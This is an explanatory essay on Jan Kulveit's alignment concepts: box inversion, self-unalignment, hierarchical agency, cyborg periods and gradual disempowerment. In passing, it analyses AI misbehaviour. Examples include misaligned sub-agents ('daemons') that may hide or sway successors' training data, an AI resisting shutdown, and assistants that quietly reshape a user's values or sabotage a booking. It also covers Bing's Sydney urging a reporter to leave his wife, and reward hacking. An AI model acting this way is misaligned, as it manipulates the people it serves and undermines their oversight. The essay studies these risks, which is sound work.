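# Jan Kulveit's Concepts and Influence in AI Alignment

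## Kulveit's work and the box inversion hypothesis

Jan Kulveit is a researcher at Charles University in Prague who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Alone or with co-authors, he introduced the ideas of box inversion, self-unalignment, hierarchical agency, cyborg periods and gradual disempowerment. These ideas mostly concern cases where people, companies, states and many AI systems affect one another, or where the person in charge of an AI system wants incompatible things. Much other alignment research starts from one AI system with one person or company in charge of it.

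Kulveit came to AI alignment from physics, where he says he studied phase transitions, networks and complex systems. His profile at the research training programme MATS, *Jan Kulveit*, lists a physics doctorate from Charles University and then a fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University institute where he worked on existential risk. During the Covid pandemic he co-founded a forecasting project and advised the World Health Organization and the Czech government, among others. After Oxford he set up the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) in Prague. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, posted in June 2022, names Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak as the core of the group. ACS belongs to the Center for Theoretical Study, a small interdisciplinary institute at Charles University, and a nonprofit also supports it. The institute's page *Natural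 and artificial intelligence* lists six contributors, with Kulveit as coordinator.

### Two pictures of dangerous AI

Box inversion connects two research traditions that had little contact with each other. One is agent foundations, theoretical research on what an intelligent agent is and how a very capable one could be made safe. According to *Some summaries of agent foundations work*, a common motive for this research is that most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a powerful agent with a goal that people do not want it to have, and the models of agency in game theory and reinforcement learning do not seem good enough to analyse that danger. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, is the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the tradition's main institution. Its topics include how a system should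 model the world and make decisions, and how to design it so that mistakes are survivable. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, starts from the fact that a real agent is a physical object inside the world it reasons about. Its parts can change, and they can work against each other.

The other tradition comes from the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler objected to imagining advanced AI as a single mind with goals. Companies and laboratories build AI systems to perform tasks, including the development of more AI. In this picture, which Drexler named Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), the range of automated services grows until it covers practically everything, and general intelligence belongs to the whole collection. Agents still exist, but as one kind of product. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*,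 Drexler said that "comprehensive" conveys what "general" conveys in "artificial general intelligence", without suggesting an agent.

Agent foundations researchers pictured a superintelligence in a box and asked how anyone could keep it there. Drexler considered the box an idealisation, because the AI systems outside it would together always have more capacity than any one system inside.

### The hypothesis

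In late 2018, researchers from FHI, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality held a retreat to find out where exactly they disagreed, with Drexler and Garrabrant at the centre of the discussion. Kulveit's idea came out of that retreat. He spent two years trying to write it up clearly and still found the result "quite inadequate", but in October 2020 he posted it as *Box inversion hypothesis*, hoping that somebody else would understand it and explain it better. Nobody did, and in November 2023 he rewrote it as *Box inversion revisited*, remarking that the first version was so dense that almost nobody could understand it.

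The 2020 post makes two claims. The first is that the technical problems of agent foundations and some of the technical problems that CAIS implies have something close to a duality, or an isomorphism (a one-to-one matching that preserves structure). The second is that the match covers enough properties for some solutions in one agenda to become solutions in the other.

The box inversion hypothesis takes its name from a transformation in plane geometry. Inversion in a circle of radius r moves a point at distance d from the centre along the same ray to distance r²/d. If r is 1, a point at distance 0.5 moves to 2, and a point at 0.01 moves to 100. Inversion swaps the inside and outside of the circle, leaves points on the circle in place, and is undefined at the centre. It badly distorts distances, but two curves that cross before the inversion still cross after it. Kulveit wanted a metaphor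 in which objects similarly move and look different while certain relations between them survive. In the original picture, a box full of intelligence sits in the middle of the human world and may blow up. In the inverted picture, the box holds humanity and its values, and the intelligence outside may crush it.

### The paired problems

Kulveit develops the pairing of "daemons" with "molochs" most fully. In agent foundations, a daemon is a misaligned part that arises inside an AI system during training and pursues its own goal. A moloch is a pattern of competition that nobody chose or can leave, and that begins to behave as though it had aims. The 2023 version gives the example of scientists writing grant applications.

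Suppose ten laboratories compete for three grants, and each spends two weeks on its application. The funder wants the most promising research but has only the applications to go by, so its search is imperfect. If one laboratory spends four weeks instead, it improves its application and its chances of funding, but not its research. The other nine laboratories' chances fall until they do the same. Once all ten spend four weeks, the funder still awards three grants, but the laboratories together lose twenty more weeks of research in every round. A laboratory that returns to two weeks will probably lose its funding to one that has not. Each laboratory would also have a reason to break an agreement to cap writing time.

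Kulveit finds the same three ingredients in the training of an AI system: an imperfect search, a way to exploit the imperfection, and a feedback loop that rewards whatever exploits it. Training searches for a model that scores well, but a high score is an imperfect sign of the behaviour the developers want. A component that raises the score, or protects its own influence, in an unintended way can therefore grow. Kulveit doubts that current language models will manipulate their own training from within, and thinks AI systems are more likely to affect their successors' training data. In the training case the problem is in a part of the system, while in the other case it is in a pattern made up of many systems. Whether to call it a sub-agent or a super-agent depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

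The two problems start in similar ways, but their results are less alike. A daemon is supposed to be an optimiser in its own right, able to plan and perhaps to hide. The grant race wastes everybody's time, but it does not plan anything. Kulveit's larger example is a market economy, which continually adjusts production to what consumers will pay for. The danger there is a web of automated companies that trade mostly with one another and no longer depend on human demand. This hypothetical web is closer to an agent with the wrong goal. In his 2019 report, Drexler also warned that coupled services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and recommended studying it with agent-centred models because no clear line separates agents from non-agents. So part of this pair was already in CAIS, and Kulveit's contribution was to treat it as one instance of a general pattern.

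A second pair matches ontologies with service catalogues. An ontology is the set of concepts that a system uses to divide up the world. People will struggle to steer an AI system whose concepts are alien, but instructions written in human concepts may not cover situations that humans have never met. The counterpart in CAIS is the catalogue that translates a customer's request into a type of computation. Safety depends partly on this catalogue, because the authorities can arrest somebody who orders a service to destroy the world only if they recognise the order. That becomes hard once most services take non-human inputs from other services and return non-human outputs. Kulveit's real-world example is the EU's AI Act, which legislators had spent years organising around dangerous applications. ChatGPT then made it obvious that language models' abilities depended on the scale of training, regardless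 of the developer's intended application.

This is probably the most convincing of the pairs, but an inversion may not be needed to explain it. Classifications break down when new cases arise that they were not made for, in tax codes as well as in AI systems. The pair shows that both research traditions face a common difficulty, but not that turning one picture inside out produces the other.

The 2020 list also treats services that addict their users as the counterpart of an AI that manipulates its operator. The idea of addictive services again comes from Drexler, whose report describes the scope for AI systems "to please the people they harm".

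The last pair concerns what Kulveit regards as the hard core of safety. In agent foundations, the core is corrigibility, the disposition of an AI system to accept correction from people. Almost any capable system will acquire arithmetic, planning and a model of the world, because these help with nearly every task. Nothing comparable pushes systems toward doing what humans want, so developers have to select for that deliberately. They then have to make sure that it survives as the system grows more powerful, that no other part of the system overrides it, and that the system doesn't satisfy it by changing what humans want.

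On the CAIS side, the counterpart is designing security services that protect people from the rest of the ecosystem. Kulveit writes that these services may be overpowered by stronger systems, turn into a dictatorship, or evolve into something so far from human that nobody can tell what they are doing. Drexler was more hopeful. He argued that a world that used superintelligent services to design and rehearse its defences in advance could live alongside unaligned agents. His argument is mainly about building a strong enough defence, while Kulveit asks whether the defence would keep serving people once it existed. Drexler's report leaves open the underlying questions of law and political order.

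### An economy that serves people

From this last pair, Kulveit concludes in 2023 that if corrigibility is unnatural for a powerful AI, an economy that serves humans is also "unnatural in the long run". The economy serves humans now because they hold economic power. By his figure, labour receives about 60% of GDP in developed countries, and he asks what would happen if that share fell a hundredfold, to 0.6%.

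The fall in the labour share is a thought experiment, not a forecast, and the share is an imperfect measure of human economic power because people also receive income as owners and through the state. If ownership of AI systems were widespread, human demand could continue to steer production even if wages almost vanished. Growth could also keep total wages from falling, since 0.6% of output in an economy a hundred times larger would equal all of today's wages. Kulveit's argument can withstand both points because it is about bargaining power more than living standards. People who live on dividends or transfers depend on institutions to honour their claims, and those institutions would no longer need their work.

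He defended this step in Daniel Filan's 2024 interview *32 - Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. He said states and companies treat people fairly well largely because they run on human brains. He compared this to countries rich in oil or diamonds, where rulers need their citizens less and democracy does worse on average. Filan pointed to Norway and Australia, which are democracies with enormous natural resources. Kulveit replied that such countries had decent institutions before they had the resource income, and that single cases are weak evidence about an average tendency. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that good institutions may outlast the dependence that produced them. If so, the order of events matters, and the outcome is less fixed than "unnatural" suggests.

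Scott Alexander had already raised this worry in *Ascended Economy?*, an essay Kulveit cites, which imagined economic activity drifting away from human control until no connection remained. A commenter in *What's the difference between GAI and a government*, a forum thread from the same week as the 2020 post, suggested that democracy works only because satisfied and educated people are more productive, and that human-level AI would remove this restraint. Kulveit tied the worry to a technical problem in alignment, and he and his co-authors later expanded his version into the theory of gradual disempowerment.

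### Mathematics or analogy

A commenter on the 2020 post asked whether the inversion was a true mathematical mapping or a conceptual one with mathematics as the analogy. The commenter also asked what, if the geometry mattered, corresponded to the centre of the circle, which has no image, and what the distorted distances stood for. In the rewrite, Kulveit says he has no satisfying formalisation, but he offers an intuition about Markov blankets, the statistical boundaries that separate the inside of a system from its surroundings. He suggests that one should perhaps look at the boundaries around a single AI, around an ecosystem of AIs and around humanity, and that the exact structure inside each might not matter very much. To establish an isomorphism, future work would still have to define the problems on each side, the map between them and the relations that the map preserves.

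Kulveit also reports that GPT-4 could extend the pattern from his description. He gives one example, picked from about ten attempts, in which an AI that resists shutdown corresponds to an ecosystem whose feedback loops resist change. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because an analogy that can be extended to almost any new case rules out very little.

The second proposition is more useful than the first but has less support. Neither post gives an example of a solution that somebody carried from one agenda to the other, and at least one important remedy seems hard to transfer. Drexler wants diverse AI systems to compete and check one another, which makes conflict between the parts a source of safety, whereas in *Embedded Agency* parts that work at cross purposes are one of the problems to overcome. In October 2023, Kulveit was fairly optimistic that known techniques could almost align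 a roughly human-level system with the company developing it, yet he guessed that most of the unmitigated existential risk from AI lay in the ecosystem versions of the problems. These two views are compatible, but if solutions transferred easily, progress on aligning single systems should have reduced the ecosystem risk as well.

Some researchers reject the symmetry altogether. ACS began from the idea that alignment problems arise at every boundary between systems with different goals, and that these problems interact strongly. Its announcement described a "deep connection" between the boxed AI and the ecosystem as quite likely. A commenter replied that the problem at the boundary between developers and a single AI is hugely harder and more lethal than the others, and different in kind. If the commenter is right, the problems Kulveit pairs may look alike but require different skills.

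Later developments have at least made it harder to distinguish one AI system from many. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a 2023 review of CAIS, Drexler wrote that the abstract model still fitted well, but admitted to having expected specialised systems for specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise and write code. Drexler also thought that general agents might be easier to build than the report had supposed. This supports Kulveit's argument that people learn what counts as one individual from experience with humans, and that this understanding does not carry over to AI. Whether a thousand copies of a model working on different tasks are one system or a thousand depends partly on how one describes them.

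### Who used the idea

By June 2026, the forum mirror GreaterWrong listed only eight links to the *Box inversion hypothesis* post. Two were from copies of Kulveit's own rewrite, one was from the ACS announcement, and one was from a comment beneath that announcement. The other four included links from an article on the forum's review of posts from 2020 and a thread about governments.

Two of the links show a definite use. In *nora's Quick takes* (2021), Nora Ammann argued for "epistemic translation", making knowledge from one field usable in another, and compared it to looking at a cube from several sides. Ammann gave box inversion as an example from AI alignment. Ammann later joined ACS and co-founded PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, so this use came from someone close to Kulveit's circle. In *Some comments on the CAIS paradigm*, TJ and Rose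 set out to connect CAIS with other ways of thinking about safety. Their one post, from November 2022, explains CAIS by comparing advanced AI to an economy. It borrows Kulveit's description of CAIS as a view rooted in engineering and physics, and it matches addictive services with reward hacking, in which an AI system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. This pairing resembles Kulveit's, but the post does not develop or test his general claim.

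ACS continued to study the subject but mostly stopped using the geometry. Its 2022 programme includes research on ecosystems of AI services and how molochs emerge in them, but gives priority to the more general question of how to describe an agent whose parts are also agents.

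## Self-unalignment and hierarchical agency

The person an AI system serves may also have parts that want different things. In *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), Kulveit and Rose Hadshar argued that this makes the usual aim of alignment much less definite than it sounds. The ideas were mostly Kulveit's, and Hadshar did most of the writing.

"The Self-Unalignment Problem" starts from an outline that most alignment proposals share, in which some relation between an AI system A and a person or group H should result in A doing what H wants. Researchers disagree about the relation. For instance, some want A to learn H's preferences by observation, and others want A to accept H's corrections. Researchers pay less attention to what H is like.

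Kulveit and Hadshar ask whether alignment is reflexive, that is, whether H is always aligned with H. If "aligned with H" means "acts as H would approve of after careful thought", then a smoker who wants to stop is not aligned with himself. For most definitions in use, they find either that H fails this test or that nobody can tell. Failing it does not rule out a proposal, since a good doctor may look after the smoker's interests better than the smoker does. But the doctor has to decide which of the smoker's wishes to serve, and the designer of an AI system has to make the same kind of choice.

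In their toy model, H has a set of parts p₁ to pₙ with different goals, a shared model of the world, and an aggregation rule Σ that turns what the parts want into action. In an electorate, the parts are the voters and Σ is the voting system. "What H wants" could then mean the output of Σ or what the individual parts want. It could also mean the output of a better, Pareto-optimal rule, under which no part could get more of what it wants without another getting less.

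### One request, three ways to obey it

One of their examples is a worker who asks an AI assistant for help becoming more productive. Suppose the worker has four parts, concerned with career, friends, family and sport, and Σ currently gives the career part eight hours a day.

The assistant might align with the output of Σ, which here is the request. If it is capable, it will learn what lies behind the request, including the worker's parts and how the worker weighs them. It may then find that the easiest way to make the worker focus more on work is to make them care less about friends, family and sport. Soon the worker puts in ten hours a day and reports being satisfied, because the parts that would have objected have grown weak. The assistant may correctly believe that the worker would not "really" have wanted this, but do it anyway because its target was the request.

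The assistant might instead align with the parts. It would learn what each one wants and replace Σ with a more thorough process, as if the parts had years to bargain. Kulveit and Hadshar give the example of a user who wants a holiday with a partner. The AI works out that after long reflection the user would leave the partner, so it books a horrible place to bring on the break-up. By the same reasoning, the productivity assistant could conclude that three of the worker's four parts would gain if the worker lost the job, and give advice accordingly. It might be right about the parts, but it would be ignoring the worker's own way of weighing them.

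The last possibility is to train a large model on everything, including the parts, Σ and the world model, and then make it more capable. Kulveit and Hadshar think this is roughly what happens with language models, and what happens if developers ignore the problem. They worry that the components may not grow in proportion. If career and friendship start with equal influence, and extra computing power makes career ten times as effective but friendship only twice as effective, career ends up with about 83% of their combined influence. A shift in this direction would not be surprising, because it is easier to count completed tasks than to measure how good a friend someone is.

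They give no measurements of such uneven growth, so this third failure is a possibility, not a known effect. Kulveit later suggested to Filan that researchers could study a simple version with board games. A position that is even between two weak players may be clearly lost for one side when both play better. If the same holds for bargains, a fair compromise between parts of limited intelligence might stop being fair once they all get smarter.

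Kulveit and Hadshar also discuss Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, which told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Most people took this as a plain failure of alignment, though the reporter presumably wanted a gripping story and got one. Microsoft had apparently instructed the chatbot to be engaging, and some people at the company may have enjoyed the publicity while others dreaded it. Kulveit and Hadshar conclude that almost any behaviour counts as aligned under some reading of what people want, not that Sydney was well aligned. This is a good reason to choose the reading in advance, but it does little to explain why Sydney behaved as it did.

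### Existing ways to combine preferences

The post reviews the main existing theories that deal with conflicting preferences. The most precise result is a theorem by the AI researcher Andrew Critch about a machine that serves two players with different beliefs. If the machine's policy is Pareto-optimal, it must over time give more weight to the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. Suppose the players start with equal weight, and every day one gives a probability of 0.8 to what then happens while the other gives it 0.4. The ratio of their weights doubles daily, reaching 1,024 to 1 after ten days. Both players would agree to this beforehand, because each expects to be the better forecaster.

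Kulveit and Hadshar like the theorem but find the result "somewhat cruel". A part of a person could lose influence because it forecasts badly, even if its goal matters no less. Parts must also divide their limited capacity between forecasting and working out what they value, so parts with simple values would have an advantage. This objection is fair, but it goes beyond their own toy model, in which the parts share one model of the world, so their forecasts never differ and the weights never change.

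They make a related complaint about social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways to aggregate preferences. It usually assumes that everyone shares a world model, and as far as they know it has little to offer on limited reasoning or changing preferences. Markets would probably be part of a solution, but if computing power were the currency, values that take little computing power would get a larger share, or complex values would come under pressure to become simpler. Markets also need rules and regulators, since participants can collude.

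Coherent extrapolated volition is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Kulveit and Hadshar think the proposal addresses the right problem but leaves out how to write it as a training objective. Kulveit was blunter a year later, telling Filan it was "just not a solution" and asking what its equations looked like.

An AI could also take account of preferences about preferences, such as the worker's wish to be somebody who puts family first. Kulveit and Hadshar expect this to move the conflict up a level, because a person may have many stable combinations of preferences and higher-order preferences. One commenter accepted this, writing that many of the stable outcomes are good and that any method that finds a unique answer must be biasing the result somewhere. The reply was that the danger lies less in the number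 of outcomes than in starting a process without understanding it. Humans who deliberate in a box for thousands of years would probably reach something reasonable by human standards, but a series of GPT models that deliberate for as long, and decide how to train their successors, might not.

Another commenter wanted to stop trying to infer values and have an AI do what people tell it to while avoiding damage. They argued that death, injury and the destruction of civilisation are easier to define than the good life, and that existing laws already cover much of this. A second participant doubted that even these are easy to define, asking whether uploading a mind to a computer is death and whether cosmetic surgery is an injury. The more direct answer in the thread was that "do what I said" is itself one of the options in the toy model, roughly alignment with the output of Σ. Understanding an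 instruction takes a fairly complex model of what the words mean, a strict ban on damage can amount to a ban on doing anything, and a strong learner will find out what led the person to say the words anyway.

The proposal may still work for a household robot, as its author suggested, because such a robot can learn from many examples which outcomes are bad. It is less useful for the productivity assistant, because someone who gradually loses interest in their friends has not died or been injured, and no law forbids an assistant from encouraging that change.

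### Agents made of agents

Kulveit's favoured remedy is a mathematical theory of hierarchical agency. After several attempts at an introduction ended as drafts, he explained the idea to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and published the edited conversation as *Hierarchical Agency* in November 2024.

A corporation consists of departments, which consist of people, and Kulveit treats each level as a possible agent. To decide whether a collective is an agent, he uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Taking this stance means predicting a system from the beliefs and desires one attributes to it, rather than from the laws of physics or the purpose of its design. Kulveit considers a system an agent if the intentional stance gives a short and efficient description of it. For example, "the cat is chasing the mouse" replaces an enormously long physical description.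 By this test, an ant colony is probably an agent, but a crowd in a shopping centre probably is not.

A superagent in this sense need not be powerful. Kulveit's example is a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has some agency, though much less than any of its members. Philosophers had already worked on when a group counts as an agent. Champagne (2012), reviewing *Group Agency* by Christian List and Philip Pettit, notes that in their account only some collectives qualify, and that much depends on how a collective combines its members' attitudes and actions. Kulveit also calls for a single mathematics that covers both the group and its members.

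Kulveit sets three requirements for a theory of hierarchical agency. It must be scale-free, with objects of the same type at every level, so that the same mathematics applies when one goes up a level. It must be expressive enough for real situations, including conflict between levels and cases where the whole gains agency while its parts lose it. And its objects must represent intentions, something like goals and beliefs.

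A cult, an example Kulveit described to Filan, best shows why this is hard. The members approve of what they are doing, and their preferences match what the cult wants. Nothing is wrong here under a theory based only on whether people get what they currently prefer, yet the members seem to have lost some of their agency to the group. In a family that works well, by contrast, both the family and its members can do more. The first version of the productivity assistant resembles the cult because it removes the conflict by changing the parts.

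Game theory describes conflict and cooperation between agents on the same level, such as two people or two countries. It is much less useful for describing the relation between a country and its citizens. Voting passes preferences from the lower level to the upper, but the result is typically something like a contract rather than an agent that could want something from the voters.

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames come closer. A frame is in effect a table, with the agent's possible choices as rows, the environment's as columns, and the resulting world in each cell. One can divide the same world into agent and environment in several ways, which suits agents made of parts. But the table doesn't include the agent's preferences among worlds, so it can't represent a corporation wanting its employees to be more loyal.

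Kulveit thinks markets are especially good, among existing formalisms, at representing influence in both directions, since traders affect prices and respond to them. But a trader can do little except place orders, while real people also advise one another, make side deals and sabotage themselves. Filan added that in one model of this kind, where small agents bid for control of a larger agent's actions, every bidder needs a regular income or the unlucky ones drop out permanently.

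### Active inference

Kulveit has more hope for active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and the signal sent up from the senses is mainly the prediction error. If I predict a cup of tea in my hand and there isn't one, I can reduce the error by revising the prediction or by picking up the cup. Active inference describes both with the same equations.

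On its own, this would produce a creature that only seeks predictable surroundings. The theory therefore needs some predictions that evidence does not change, called fixed priors, which function as goals. For example, a person whose body expects a temperature of 37 degrees but senses 36 cannot lower the expectation to match, so they have to shiver or put on a sweater.

The theory is appealing for hierarchical agency because everything in it is roughly a belief. A corporation's wish for loyal employees would be a prediction about them that resists revision, the same kind of object as an employee's own goals. In the versions closest to neuroscience, influence also runs both ways between levels, with predictions passing down and errors passing up.

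Prediction error alone still doesn't separate a cult from a happy family, because a cult member who predicts obedience and then obeys produces very little error at either level. The theory would need another measure, perhaps of how much each level is able to do, and Kulveit does not claim to have one. He compares active inference to physics in the 1920s, when quantum mechanics was useful but confusing, and suspects that attempts to explain all living things with active inference may be too bold.

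He has also applied the theory to language models. *Predictive Minds*, a paper he co-wrote in 2023, treats them as unusual active inference agents that predict their input well but lack a fast feedback loop from their actions to their learning. While looking for the general formalism, ACS has run experiments in which language models negotiate for people, for instance over the sale of a car. A buyer's model that has learned to be helpful should not, for that reason alone, believe the seller's model.

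### Objections to the theory

A commenter on the 2024 post worried that the culture of AI alignment pushes its most serious people too far towards formal mathematics. Economists and psychologists use mathematics for parts of their subjects, but they combine many tools to understand a complex system. Kulveit replied that AI training needs specifications that hold up as systems become more intelligent. For example, one can tell a model to minimise the KL divergence between two probability distributions, a measure of how far one is from the other, or tell it in English to make what it reads less surprising. The English instruction depends on how the model represents "surprising", which heavy training may distort.

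This is a good argument for having a formal specification, but it doesn't show that one exists for kindness or fairness, which Kulveit hopes to express formally. One commenter rejected the premise, arguing that multi-agent models fit the human mind poorly and are more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. If that is right, the theory doesn't apply to individuals but could still apply to firms and states. The self-unalignment problem would also remain, because the toy model allows for parts that are not agents.

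One reviewer agreed that systems of many agents matter but was not convinced by the hierarchical frame. The reviewer thought the question was when a group of agents can be regarded as a single agent, and that a good answer might even let alignment researchers treat people as single agents after all. The reviewer sketched a toy model in which a choice shows intent if some set of beliefs and goals would make it better than every alternative.

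Two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin. If both toss, each can have individual intent, but the pair has no collective intent. Tossing makes sense for a player who expects the other to exploit any fixed choice. For the pair, the four possible results are equally likely, so whatever the pair's goal, the value of tossing is the average of the four results' values. That average can't exceed the highest of the four, so some fixed pair of choices is always at least as good. If one player instead picks heads and the other tails, their choice is the best one for a goal that values only that result, so the pair has collective intent.

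The model uses the same definition for individuals and groups and includes goals, so it partly meets Kulveit's first and third requirements. But two strangers satisfy the definition once each makes a fixed choice. The model also doesn't describe what a group wants its members to become, and its author called it extremely simplistic.

### Who else works on this

*Aligning what?*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, places Kulveit's post within work on alignment above and below the level of the individual AI. It estimates that the equivalent of five to ten people work on this full time, and names Richard Ngo, Emmett Shear and Shear's company Softmax alongside Kulveit. Being listed together does not show that Kulveit influenced Softmax.

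Ngo's programme is the closest to Kulveit's. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he treats the principles of agency as scale-free, so he thinks evidence from economics or politics can improve technical alignment work. After leaving OpenAI, he began developing a theory of "coalitional agency", in which agents consist of subagents that both cooperate and compete.

One argument for it concerns Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible and decide to merge into one agent. The standard theory gives the new agent a weighted average of their two utilities. With weights of 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, an even split scores 0.5 and giving everything to Alice scores 0.6, so Bob gets nothing. With equal weights, the agent is indifferent to who gets the cake, so no choice of weights makes it prefer a fair division.

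Ngo therefore suggests that the two agree on a procedure that neither gains by cheating, such as one cutting and the other choosing. But a procedure has no beliefs or goals of its own, which is the difficulty behind Kulveit's first requirement. Ngo hypothesizes that in many cases bargaining would lead to a system with an internal prediction market, whose prices serve as beliefs, and an internal vote, whose results serve as goals. Proving this would bring the theory much closer to what Kulveit is looking for.

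Kulveit and Ngo have influenced each other's discussion of the subject, but Ngo's theory is not derived from Kulveit's. Ngo traces the broad idea to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind* (1986), and Kulveit says in his post that the new formalism should help with value systematization, an earlier concept of Ngo's. Ngo has objected to the word "hierarchical", because a theory with three layers that do three different things would be hierarchical without being scale-free. They also disagree about active inference, which Ngo admires but thinks cannot yet describe goals that compete strategically inside one agent.

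Equilibria, a research network, seems to have come to similar ideas in a different way. Its research proposal, *A Phylogeny of Agents*, starts from Dennett and from a Google DeepMind argument that whether something is an agent depends on the frame one uses. An economist can describe an ant colony as a market, and a biologist can describe it as an organism. Similarly, an automated company might look aligned in one description and misaligned in another. Equilibria wants to trace how the different descriptions developed and find out which can be combined. Kulveit wants one formalism for all levels, so the two projects are similar mostly because both draw on Dennett.

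Biologists have developed similar ideas. According to *Properties of current AIs and some predictions*, the biologist Michael Levin holds that we should decide how much agency to attribute to a system by testing which model best predicts and controls it. Bennett (2024) describes similar dynamics of adaptation at every scale from cells to ecosystems, but to explain why living things use data and energy more efficiently than current AI, not to address how a whole should treat its parts.

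Kulveit's closest institutional ties are with PIBBSS, Nora Ammann's programme. He told Filan that Ammann's co-founders were TJ Jha and Anna Gajdova. Ammann led PIBBSS from 2021 and for a while also worked half-time at ACS as a research manager and researcher. In *New Executive Team & Board*, Ammann announced a move to the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, and a seat on the PIBBSS board. PIBBSS has since been renamed Principles of Intelligence, and its page *Connecting scientists* lists Kulveit in its community of researchers, mentors and advisors.

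In April 2025, PIBBSS received three grants totalling $1,686,290 for its summer fellowship, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*. The money supports research on parallels between natural and artificial intelligence in general, and the fellows' subjects vary widely. Gabriel Weil, for example, used a fellowship to work on suing AI laboratories over the risks they create, a project Kulveit said ACS would not have taken on.

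## Cyborg periods and gradual disempowerment

*Cyborg Periods*, a February 2023 post by Kulveit and Hadshar, discusses when AI systems will take over the work that people now do in companies, states and research groups. The ideas were again mostly Kulveit's and the writing mostly Hadshar's. They thought AI would probably overtake people at different times in different kinds of work, so talk of a single "AI transition" leaves out too much.

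### Human, cyborg and AI periods

In the human period of a domain, people clearly outperform AI systems, though AI may begin to help a little. In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, so a team of both does better than either alone. In the AI period, AI systems are clearly stronger, and human contributions add almost nothing or do harm. A domain might pass through the cyborg period very quickly, skip it, or never leave it.

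In 2023, Kulveit and Hadshar placed alignment research and high-level decisions in organisations in the human period. They placed programming, trading and visual art in the cyborg period, and chess, go and shogi in the AI period.

A commenter proposed telling the periods apart by asking how best to spend $1,000 on a project. In the human period, all of it should go to people. In the cyborg period, it should be split between people and AI, and some split would still be best even if prices changed about tenfold. In the AI period, all of it should go to AI, and moving even one dollar to a person would make the result worse.

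The condition about prices matters. Suppose a project's value is √(h × a), where h is the amount of human work and a the amount of AI work, and each costs $1 per unit. With a $1,000 budget, spending $500 on each gives a value of 500, while spending it all on either gives zero. If AI work becomes ten times as expensive, the value falls to about 158, but the best split is still $500 each, so this is a cyborg project. If people and AI do interchangeable work, so that the value is h + a, the cheaper one should get the whole budget. Some firms may then pay people while others pay for AI, but combining them brings no benefit.

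The commenter admitted that the test was not well formalised. Artists already use AI in parts of their business, so one has to draw a somewhat artificial boundary around the core of the work. Even a very capable and well-aligned AI would need people to tell it what they want, and the commenter didn't know whether to count that as part of the cyborg period. Still, one can measure spending, and the commenter suggested starting with the share that goes to AI in quantitative trading, programming and advertising.

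### The dispute over chess

Another commenter questioned whether chess belonged in the AI period, citing an online discussion in which human-engine teams still seemed to beat engines. A third commenter argued that a team can't be weaker than its engine, because the human can always play the engine's move.

In reply, one commenter accepted that the human can copy the engine, but took this to mean that the human contributes almost nothing. The commenter also found the cited evidence weak, because it came from a 2016 interview and a chart whose engine ratings looked too low, and guessed that spending $1 million on computing power would improve play more than adding a top human player. The sceptic then asked for clear evidence that humans add nothing, and nobody in the thread supplied any.

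The disagreement is partly about definitions. If a human copies every move, the team is as strong as the engine, but the human would get none of the $1,000. Copying is also easier in chess than in most work, where a person has to spend time reading what the AI produced before deciding whether to change it. The commenter who proposed the budget test gave the example of someone whose advice is worse than the AI's in 99.9% of cases. Over 1,000 decisions, that person would offer one improvement and 999 changes for the worse, and may be unable to tell which one is the improvement.

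### Why the order matters

Kulveit and Hadshar expected transitions in research, coordination between people, persuasion, cultural evolution and long-term planning to matter most, because progress in these areas brings power in other domains. For example, AI that is very good at persuasion could affect research by making some ideas unpopular.

If AI transforms culture and AI research first, new ideologies might spread quickly and in unexpected directions. Governments might nationalise AI laboratories, or a movement might claim that handing power to AI is virtuous. If AI transforms coordination and manufacturing first, people might use fairly narrow systems to negotiate limits on more powerful ones, and a coalition might become strong enough to enforce them. Kulveit and Hadshar therefore saw at least two ways people could reduce existential risk, by automating coordination faster than they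 automate power or by automating alignment research faster than AI research.

A comment on *The first type of transformative AI*, a later forum post, describes a less hopeful sequence, in which a government with authoritarian tendencies could be the first to obtain AI that gives superior strategic insight, use it to entrench itself, and keep it secret. The commenter named Hadshar among a few people who had been thinking about such questions.

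It is unclear how much anyone can choose the order. As Drexler came to recognise, one language model can do many jobs, so a better model may advance coordination and AI research together. Organisations also affect the timing. *Building AI Research Fleets*, a forum post from January 2025, argues that AI abilities are growing faster than institutions can reorganise around AI's weaknesses. It compares research to manufacturing, where factories divided a craftsman's work into specialised tasks instead of building a mechanical craftsman. Two domains that use the same model could therefore change at very different speeds. Kulveit and Hadshar doubted that anyone could predict the path, and thought it more important to become good at correcting course.

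### The 2023 placements in 2026

Alignment research is no longer in the human period. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy. Across ten kinds of failure, the best methods significantly reduced the failure they targeted while largely preserving the model's general abilities. This part of the field is unusually well suited to automation because the AI systems could measure their progress on publicly available safety benchmarks.

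Other parts of alignment research may be much harder to automate. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes testable research from conceptual work, and judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it. If nobody can reliably tell whether a conceptual argument is right, an AI's good record on benchmarks gives limited reason to trust its answer. Alignment research as a whole is therefore probably in a cyborg period, though some narrow tasks are further along toward automation.

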